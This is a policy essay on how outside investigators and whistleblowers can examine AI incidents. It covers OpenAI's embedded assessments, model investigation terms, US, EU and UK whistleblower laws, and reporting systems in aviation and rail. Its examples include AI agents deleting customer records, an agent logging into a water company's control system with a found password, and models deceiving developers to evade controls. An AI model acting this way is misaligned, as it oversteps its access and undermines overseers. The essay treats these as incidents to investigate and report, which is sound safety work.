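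On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None is investigating a particular incident, but their terms show what an incident investigator could expect.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's pilot. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is unreleased, and read many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's independent Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted findings.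 Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access.

These terms improve on METR's August terms by giving Transluce a way to appeal and someone to read the full version, but they are worse in that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, METR could have published very little about the Hugging Face attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

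Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo considers the right to publicly explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove evidence simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or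 Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

An employee can be mistaken, so OpenAI has good reason to check what she said before it appears in print. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only a few employees had permission to talk, the company could often guess who had said it. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about her own manager could not do so in confidence, and after the October dismissals she might not try.

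Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

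The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

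Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI has so far provided considerably less. The pilots may still lead to more access, since OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Why companies set limits

Besides trade secrets and unfixed flaws, companies have practical reasons to limit an outside inquiry. The people who understand an incident best are also busy stopping it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had to collect data for METR during their own investigation. If companies expect an outside report to embarrass them, they may also stop inviting outside investigators.

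A company can reasonably postpone an interview because it is short of staff, or remove a paragraph to keep its training methods secret, but neither reason justifies excluding its safeguards from an inquiry into why they failed. If the company is worried about security, it can show the evidence to approved people on its own premises, as OpenAI did.

The argument that companies will stop inviting investigators is harder to answer. METR accepted narrow terms, and the public learned far more about the attack than it would have otherwise. If METR had refused, OpenAI might have published only its own report. In those circumstances, an investigator can reasonably accept a limit if she can tell readers about it, but she should refuse a term that forbids her to disclose the limit.

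### Model terms

In the case of the deleted customer records, the company and its outside investigator could each consult a lawyer and then sign the following terms before her first visit.

| Term | What the company and the investigator agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | She will investigate why the agent deleted the records, why nobody stopped it sooner and whether anything similar had happened before. She may look into training, alarms, staffing and management decisions. |
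| Dates | She starts with the period from January 1 to the week after the incident, and may extend it if a witness or record points to a cause outside it. |
| Records | She may search the logs, chats and alarm records herself in a secure room, and use a model that the company did not make to analyse them. |
| Access to staff | She may interview anyone who worked on or with the agent, alone. Any employee may contact her without telling the company, and she will not reveal who did. |
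| Length of stay | Ten working days in the first month, and five more at any time in the next six |
| Payment | The company pays for computing and travel but no fee. Both sides disclose any other business between them. |
| Redaction right | The company has 14 days to read the draft. It may remove only customers' data, passwords, details of unfixed flaws, and trade secrets that it identifies in writing. Details of the password flaw may appear once engineers fix it or on June 1, whichever comes first. |
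| Right to state what the company withheld | She may publish these terms and every refusal, mark each removal and say whether it affected her conclusions. The board member named in the hold notice gets her first draft and the unredacted report. |
| Protection for employees who help | The company gives its liaison the letter below, and makes the same promises to everyone the investigator interviews. |

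If the two sides disagree about any of this, an outside engineer whom both have chosen in advance decides within five working days. The company gives its liaison this letter before the investigator arrives:

> **What you may share with the outside investigator**
>
> You are our contact for the investigation of the database incident. Giving the investigator information is part of your job.
>
> You may share the following without asking us:
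>
> - logs, transcripts, chats and alarm records about the agent since January 1, including any reasoning it wrote
> - how we selected those records, and what is missing from them
> - the agent's instructions, permissions and model version, and a description of every system it could reach
> - the names and contact details of everyone who worked on or with it, including contractors and people who have left
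> - earlier failures, near misses and warnings
> - your own opinion about what went wrong, including criticism of us
>
> Please ask the head of security before you share source code, training methods, details of any unfixed flaw except the password flaw, or anything not on this list. She will answer in writing by the end of the next working day. You may tell the investigator if she refuses.
>
> Please do not hand over passwords, encryption keys or model weights, or let customers' records leave the secure room.
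>
> Please keep a short note of what you share and when. If you share something by mistake, tell us, and we will ask the investigator to delete it. We will not punish you for an honest mistake, or for anything you reasonably believed this letter allowed.
>
> For the next two years, no manager may dismiss or discipline you over your contact with the investigator without the approval of the board member named below. Before deciding, the board member must give you the specific accusation in writing and hear your answer.
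>
> We may change this list only in writing, and a change will not apply to anything you have already shared.

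## Taking safety information to the government: what the law protects

A company has to agree to a letter like this, and a company hiding an incident probably won't. Its engineers then have to rely on whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has protected workers in particular fields, such as railways and food processing, but has not done so for AI. Most engineers at US AI companies therefore depend mainly on the law of the state they work in.

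### California's general law

Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code lets an employee report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law, even if she turns out to be wrong.

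If her employer dismisses her, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this.

These rules matter because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

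Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report dangerous but legal conduct. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company legally releases the model anyway, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government. It also leaves employers free to act against employees who reveal trade secrets.

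### SB 53

California's SB 53 has protected some reports of danger since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. A red-teamer employed by such a company probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the billing system and sees an agent escape probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

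A covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. She may report a breach of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

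The danger must also come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. LawAI objected that a similar list in an early version of the bill would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for building conventional explosives, however many people might die. The final act does not cover that case either.

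Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. The early version covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI had called close to ideal. But legislators also improved the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and banning contracts that prevent protected reports. The early version had mentioned only rules and policies.

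Developers with revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and inform their officers and directors about reports each quarter. An engineer who distrusts her manager can therefore get a warning to the board without giving her name, although in a small team the details might identify her.

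Under a separate part of SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company can therefore lawfully keep quiet about many near misses. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, but SB 53 does not list the Office among the recipients of protected employee reports. An engineer who wants the act's protection can write to the attorney general instead.

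An employee who wins a retaliation case under SB 53 can get a court order against the company and recover her lawyers' fees. Two lawyers who represent whistleblowers complained in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act does not explicitly provide compensation for lost pay or distress. That is a serious omission for someone deciding whether to risk her job.

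### New York and Illinois

New York's general statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody broke a law. The worker may report to a supervisor or a public body. She must normally make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body. She does not have to if she reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it.

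Illinois's general whistleblower law similarly protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An engineer in Chicago or Manhattan is therefore protected when reporting a much smaller danger than an engineer doing the same job in San Francisco.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but it will help whistleblowers indirectly by making a failure to report an incident a breach of law. Section 740 also protects employees who report such a breach.

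### Companies with federal contracts

Two federal statutes already use the danger standard for some private employees. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and section 4701 of title 10 does the same for defence contracts. Both protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of waste and lawbreaking connected with the contract. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general, law enforcement, an official who oversees the contract, or someone at the company responsible for handling misconduct.

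Several leading AI companies have held defence contracts, so their engineers may have more protection than they realise. A company would probably argue that the law doesn't protect reports of dangers unrelated to its government work, and a lawyer could tell an engineer how courts have treated that argument. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would cover retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to congress.wiki (2026).

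### Europe and the United Kingdom

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees and suppliers' workers. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal a breach, so she need not wait for an accident. But her report must still concern a breach, and the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents mostly concerns harm that has already happened.

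She can report within the company or go straight to a public authority. She can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. If her employer punishes her after a protected report, the employer has to prove it had another reason.

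The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office's staff can send them questions through a secure inbox. The tool offered confidentiality from the start, but for about its first eight months, a report about the AI Act alone did not bring the directive's protection against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool now, but if her employer fired her for it, a European court probably couldn't give her the job back.

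In the UK, workers may disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, a breach of a legal obligation, or the deliberate concealment of either. They must reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The law makes it easiest to tell an employer, a lawyer or a regulator that the government has listed for the subject. Stricter conditions apply to telling anyone else, including a journalist. Choosing a regulator is hard for AI workers because Britain has no general AI law. A worker might go to the Information Commissioner about personal data or to the Health and Safety Executive about a factory robot, but neither is an obvious choice for a model that can attack computer networks.

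### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced that May with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover employees and independent contractors, past and present. Under the Senate's text, they could report:

- a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
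- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security

They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. The text doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days to file. The bill also allows up to six years to bring the later lawsuit, so an engineer who sees only the longer deadline could lose her case by waiting.

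Twenty-two groups urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered an amendment to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On December 1, lawmakers were still pressing to add chip export controls to it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

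The whistleblower protections had not become law by early December, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include them. If it doesn't, the original bill will expire in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill. MeriTalk quoted him then as saying that people who identify threats must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation". In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a much larger proposal with a weaker protection. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the protection as covering employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", which leaves out dangers that are legal.

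In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called this a serious defect, arguing that the protection adds little because state laws, including California's, already cover reports of lawbreaking. That is true for employees, though contractors would gain some protection. Trahan's office had signalled that it might be willing to fix the problem.

The draft would be more useful for near misses than Bullock's criticism suggests. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, although it leaves out models that deceive their developers. A company that hid a qualifying near miss would break federal law, and an engineer who reported the concealment would be protected.

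But for three years the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws it would "federalize", and says general labour protections would survive. New York's danger standard would then probably remain, because it is part of a general labour law, but Californians could lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers. Bullock warns that nobody agrees on exactly which state laws the draft would override.

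The sponsors published the draft to get comments before introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Sayidali and colleagues still described the bill as a draft in late August.

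### The laws compared

| Law | Belief required | Effect on NDAs | Main remedies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law | Bans company policies against reporting, but doesn't mention individual contracts | Job back, damages, lawyers' fees, penalty of up to $10,000 | In force |
| SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports | Court order, lawyers' fees | In force |
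| New York section 740 | Reasonable belief | No express ban | Job back, lost pay, lawyers' fees, punitive damages in the worst cases | In force |
| US contractor laws | Reasonable belief | An agreement cannot waive the protection | Job back, lost pay, damages | In force |
| EU directive | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach | A protected report does not breach them | Each country decides, within EU rules | In force |
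| UK law | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Void where they prevent a protected disclosure | Compensation with no upper limit | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reasonable belief | A contract or arbitration clause cannot waive the protection | Job back, double lost pay, damages, lawyers' fees | Bill |
| Great American AI Act | Reasonable belief | Unenforceable against a whistleblower | Much the same as the row above | Draft |

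### Must somebody have broken the law?

The case for protecting reports of danger is that the law often takes years to catch up with a new technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until courts ruled on it. They imagine a company whose own evaluators find that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee deciding whether to warn the government can't be sure that this is a crime, even though prosecutors might find one after a disaster.

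Federal employees have worked under the same "danger" standard for decades, and courts have given it limits. An employer could fairly say it needs them, because "danger" is vague, researchers disagree about which AI risks are real, and a company should be able to overrule an employee's fears without a lawsuit. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, and she won reinstatement in 2011. The courts in her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A general fear that AI may one day end badly would probably fail this test, but a log of an agent opening a water company's control system would have a good chance of passing.

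The danger standard is the better rule for incident investigation because a witness usually knows what the machine did and who ignored the warning, but may not know which statute applies. Grassley's bill sensibly also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately, so an employee couldn't use it merely to reopen a decision the company had handled well.

### Contractors, testers and shares

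Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this leaves out unpaid academics and volunteer red-teamers. It may also leave out some paid workers. If a staffing agency pays a data labeller, the AI company could ask the agency to remove her from the project and then argue that it was never her employer. METR's researchers took no fee from OpenAI, so the bill would probably not stop OpenAI from ending their access if they went to a regulator.

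A company must be able to suspend a tester who breaks its rules or attacks its customers. The law could allow that and still forbid a company to cut someone off for reporting a danger to the government. The EU directive already treats cancelling a supplier's contract early as a form of retaliation.

The bill doesn't mention shares. It bans discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which a court might apply to a company that cancels a former employee's vested equity or excludes her from a share sale. But Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might also find the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. Doubling lost pay would do little for an engineer who could earn the same salary elsewhere but would lose $2 million in shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names the loss of equity as a form of retaliation, which wouldn't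 cost honest companies anything.

They also propose that the law penalise companies for imposing silencing agreements, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does. The current bills would only make such agreements unenforceable.

### Telling a safety group or a reporter

None of the US laws or bills in the table clearly protects an AI company employee who takes confidential information to a private safety group or the press. Bullock and Arnold think it sensible to protect reports of danger only when they go to the government or to recipients inside the company, because of the risk to trade secrets. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, Bullock said the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups.

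Officials who receive safety information may do nothing with it. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, learned that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights during a hijacking alert. He complained to his supervisor and an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. The government reversed the plan and later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean because no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure. Federal employees can sometimes go to the press with legal protection, but private-sector AI engineers generally cannot.

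Bullock is right that giving a safety group unrestricted access to a company's secrets is risky. A small nonprofit may be easy to hack, and nobody has checked whether it can keep a model's weaknesses confidential. But the Great American AI Act would license independent auditors and give them access to unredacted company records. Congress could protect disclosures to those auditors, since they would already have the evidence and a duty to report to the government. For disclosures to the press, the EU's rule is a reasonable compromise, because it gives officials a deadline and lets the witness go public if they miss it.

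### Trade secrets and security

Grassley's bill has a gap that its supporters could easily fix. The federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. The bill leaves that immunity unchanged and protects only "lawful" acts. If an engineer gave a regulator technical details of a dangerous but legal model, the company might still be able to sue her under trade-secret law, and could argue that the bill didn't protect her because her disclosure was unlawful. Congress should extend the immunity to every report the bill allows.

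The bill also creates no office to receive reports. LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline with staff who know how to handle sensitive AI information. If companies fear leaks, legislators could protect reports of danger only when they are made to that office. This would improve security, but an engineer who distrusted the office would have no other protected way to report. It would be safer to let her choose among the office, an inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress, all of which can receive classified material.

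### Does protection work?

The most relevant evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. US employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but over several decades state courts began to let employees sue over dismissals that violated public policy, such as being fired for reporting a hazard. States adopted this rule at different times, so in *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Matthew Johnson, Daniel Schwab and Patrick Koval compared how injuries changed in states with and without it. They found that the protection reduced injuries.

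This design is better than simply comparing states with strong and weak laws, because those states may differ in many other ways. But it has limits as evidence about AI. A factory worker who reports a dangerous press is protecting herself and her friends, while an AI engineer is usually protecting strangers. Injuries are also frequent enough to count, whereas no statistical study would detect the effect of a law that prevented one catastrophic AI failure in ten years.

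The results for people who complain of retaliation are much less encouraging. Under the main federal workplace-safety law, an employee has only 30 days to complain to OSHA. If OSHA takes no action, she can't sue under that law herself. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, examined 1,744 Covid-related retaliation complaints from the first months of the pandemic. OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% without an investigation, opened investigations into 20% and resolved 2%. The agency was unusually busy, and some of the remaining cases may have ended better.

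Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 early decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. These figures don't show how many of the losing complaints were justified, and they leave out employers whom the law deterred from retaliating. But an engineer who asks a lawyer about her chances will hear numbers like these. Grassley's bill would at least let her take a delayed case to a jury.

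Money also affects who comes forward. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that employees made more safety complaints to OSHA when their states offered more generous unemployment benefits. The SEC pays rewards to whistleblowers, and Bullock and Arnold report that it has given 444 of them more than $2.2 billion since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. That might be comparable to the shares an AI engineer could lose, but Grassley's bill offers no reward.

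### One engineer and four people she could tell

Suppose an engineer works on call for a large AI developer. One night, one of the developer's internal AI agents finds a password for a water company's control system and logs in. She cuts the agent off before it changes anything. Her director calls the event a false alarm and leaves it out of the report to the safety committee. She believes the danger was serious but isn't sure anyone broke a law. The table shows whether each law would protect her if it applied where she worked.

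| Law | Her manager | A state or national agency | An outside evaluator | A reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably believes someone broke a law | Same test | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only if such risks are part of her job and the danger is catastrophic, or the company broke the act | Same test, and she must choose the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
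| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, and her director already knows, so she may not have to warn the company first | No | No |
| US contractor laws | Yes, if the manager's job includes dealing with misconduct | Yes, if she chooses law enforcement or a listed federal body | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same test | Only if the company has appointed it to receive reports | If officials fail to act in time, or in an emergency |
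| UK law | Yes | Yes, if the government has listed that regulator for the subject | Under strict conditions | Under strict conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The RAISE Act would not protect her directly. Under the Great American AI Act, her protection would depend on whether the company had to report the near miss.

If she works in San Francisco, she should start by reading the safety framework that SB 53 requires her company, as a large developer, to publish and follow. If the framework commits it to recording such events and telling the safety committee about them, the director's omission may be a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect her for reporting lawbreaking, whatever her job is.

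Next she should write down what she remembers and see a lawyer. If she suspects a breach of law, she can tell the lawyer trade secrets in confidence. She should leave the logs where they are, because copying them could give the company a reason to dismiss her. With the lawyer's help, she can write to her manager and the attorney general on the same day, explain what happened, and say which logs to ask for and how soon the company will delete them. If the company dismissed her a month later, she would have written proof of when she made both reports.

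She should not tell the outside evaluator without the company's written permission, unless a lawyer finds a law that protects her. She could ask the attorney general's staff to contact the evaluator instead. A reporter could publicise the danger faster than any of them, but in California she would probably risk her job and a lawsuit by talking to one.

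## Building a confidential reporting system for AI failures and near misses

Even if the attorney general acted on her letter, engineers at other AI companies might never learn that an agent had logged in to a water company's controls. Whistleblower laws protect the person who reports a danger, but they don't require anyone to warn other companies that face it. In 1974, nobody was required to pass such warnings between US airlines either.

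### TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles away. The pilots thought this meant they could safely descend to 1,800 feet, but that height was safe only on a later part of the route. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

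Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's new anonymous reporting scheme, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). United warned its own pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. But there was no established way to warn TWA or any other airline.

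The United crew had spoken up and their employer had listened, so a new place to send reports would have achieved little unless somebody also sent out the warnings and pressed for repairs. AeroSafety World's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* recounts that the NTSB criticised the FAA for knowing about confusion over air traffic terms for several years and not clearing it up. The NTSB also thought the chart should have shown the captain that 1,800 feet was too low.

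### How the aviation system works

The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975 and planned to receive the reports itself. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who had flown too low had good reason not to report it. In August the FAA agreed that NASA, which had aviation researchers and no power to punish anyone, would receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

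NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the writer's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event, and may telephone the writer with questions.
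4. They remove everything that could identify the writer, send back the strip as a receipt and keep no copy.
5. They add the report to a public database and destroy the original. Fewer than 20% of reports get this far, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. For the rest, NASA keeps only a broad classification.

The system is therefore confidential for as long as the analysts need to ask questions, and anonymous after that.

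The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the FAA protects pilots who file reports. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use it to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets three conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must be able to show, with the returned strip, that she sent her report within 10 days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

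The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. Analysts send accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without removing the writer's name. A pilot who has damaged an aircraft should talk to a lawyer before filing a report.

The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached a reporter's confidentiality under NASA's management, and pilots seem to believe it. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month, though it lists only 8,846 for February. It puts the total since 1976 at more than 2.3 million.

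Most reports now reach NASA through an employer. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own schemes. Processing all the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 each.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts, and some have led to simple repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked an area closed to aircraft. Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show how often a hazard occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

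### The railways' close-call system

US railways tested a similar system from 2007. A federal office, and later NASA, removed the names from workers' reports and passed the reports to a team at the railway. The team of managers, union representatives and a federal inspector looked for causes and proposed fixes. Each railway signed an agreement not to discipline workers for certain kinds of event. Both the railways and the regulator gave up some of their power to punish.

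Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed four pilot sites for five years each.

| Site | Safety | Discipline and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments caused by human error fell 41%. A similar site on the same railway saw no change. | Interviewees reported about 90% fewer disciplinary hearings. The site did not continue after the pilot. |
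| 2 | Derailments of the kind that damaged switches cause fell 30%, and injuries fell 18%, but only while staff were using the system heavily. | The site continued. |
| 3 | Derailments fell 20%, which was not statistically significant. | Hearings fell 39%, saving about $890,000. The site continued. |
| 4 | No improvement | Managers disciplined some people who had reported, and trust fell. The site withdrew. |

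The best explanation of how protection might prevent accidents comes from Site 2. When a train runs through a switch set the wrong way, it damages the switch. Crews used to try to repair it themselves to avoid punishment, and a later train could derail on the botched repair. Once they had protection, they called a supervisor, who sent for a qualified mechanic. When crews stopped reporting these events, derailments rose to roughly their old level. The researchers did not choose when reporting rose and fell, so something else may have affected both reporting and derailments. Even so, the explanation is convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone analysing the reports well.

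Later evidence is weaker. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) compared accident rates at railways that had joined the system with rates at those that hadn't. Rates were sometimes lower at the railways that had joined, but not consistently, and the comparison could not separate the system's effect from that of other safety measures. Reports took 30 to 90 days to reach the railway's team, partly because NASA held each one for at least 30 days to protect the person who wrote it. Only 15.5% of the 232 fixes the researchers classified were engineering changes. Most of the others were new procedures, notices and signs.

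A large freight railway then tried the system at three of its terminals. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that staff doubted its promises of confidentiality. The railway had ended earlier safety schemes after a year and had planned the same for this one, although it later extended the pilot to about 18 months. One warning also failed to spread within the railway, just as United's had failed to spread to another company. The team at one terminal corrected some outdated terminology that was causing a safety problem there. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it hadn't proposed a wider change.

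### What hospital secrecy costs patients

Congress gave hospitals broader legal protection in 2005. Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, courts cannot order a hospital to hand over "patient safety work product". This is mainly material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024) explain in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* that Congress wanted doctors and nurses to assess care honestly without fear that their assessments would appear in a lawsuit.

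The shield can also keep facts from the person who most needs them. The Kentucky Supreme Court (2025) described a patient in a Kentucky hospital who fell on the way to the bathroom in 2022 and broke her hip. Her illness had left her in an altered mental state, and she could not remember the fall. The only person with her was a hospital caregiver. When she sued, the hospital refused to give her its 8-page incident report or its 40-page analysis of the causes.

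The court ordered the hospital to hand over the short report because state rules required staff to write it, but it protected the long one completely. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* points out that the protection has no exception for facts, even facts a patient cannot get from her medical record. This patient's lawyers could question the caregiver, but by then more than three years had passed since her fall.

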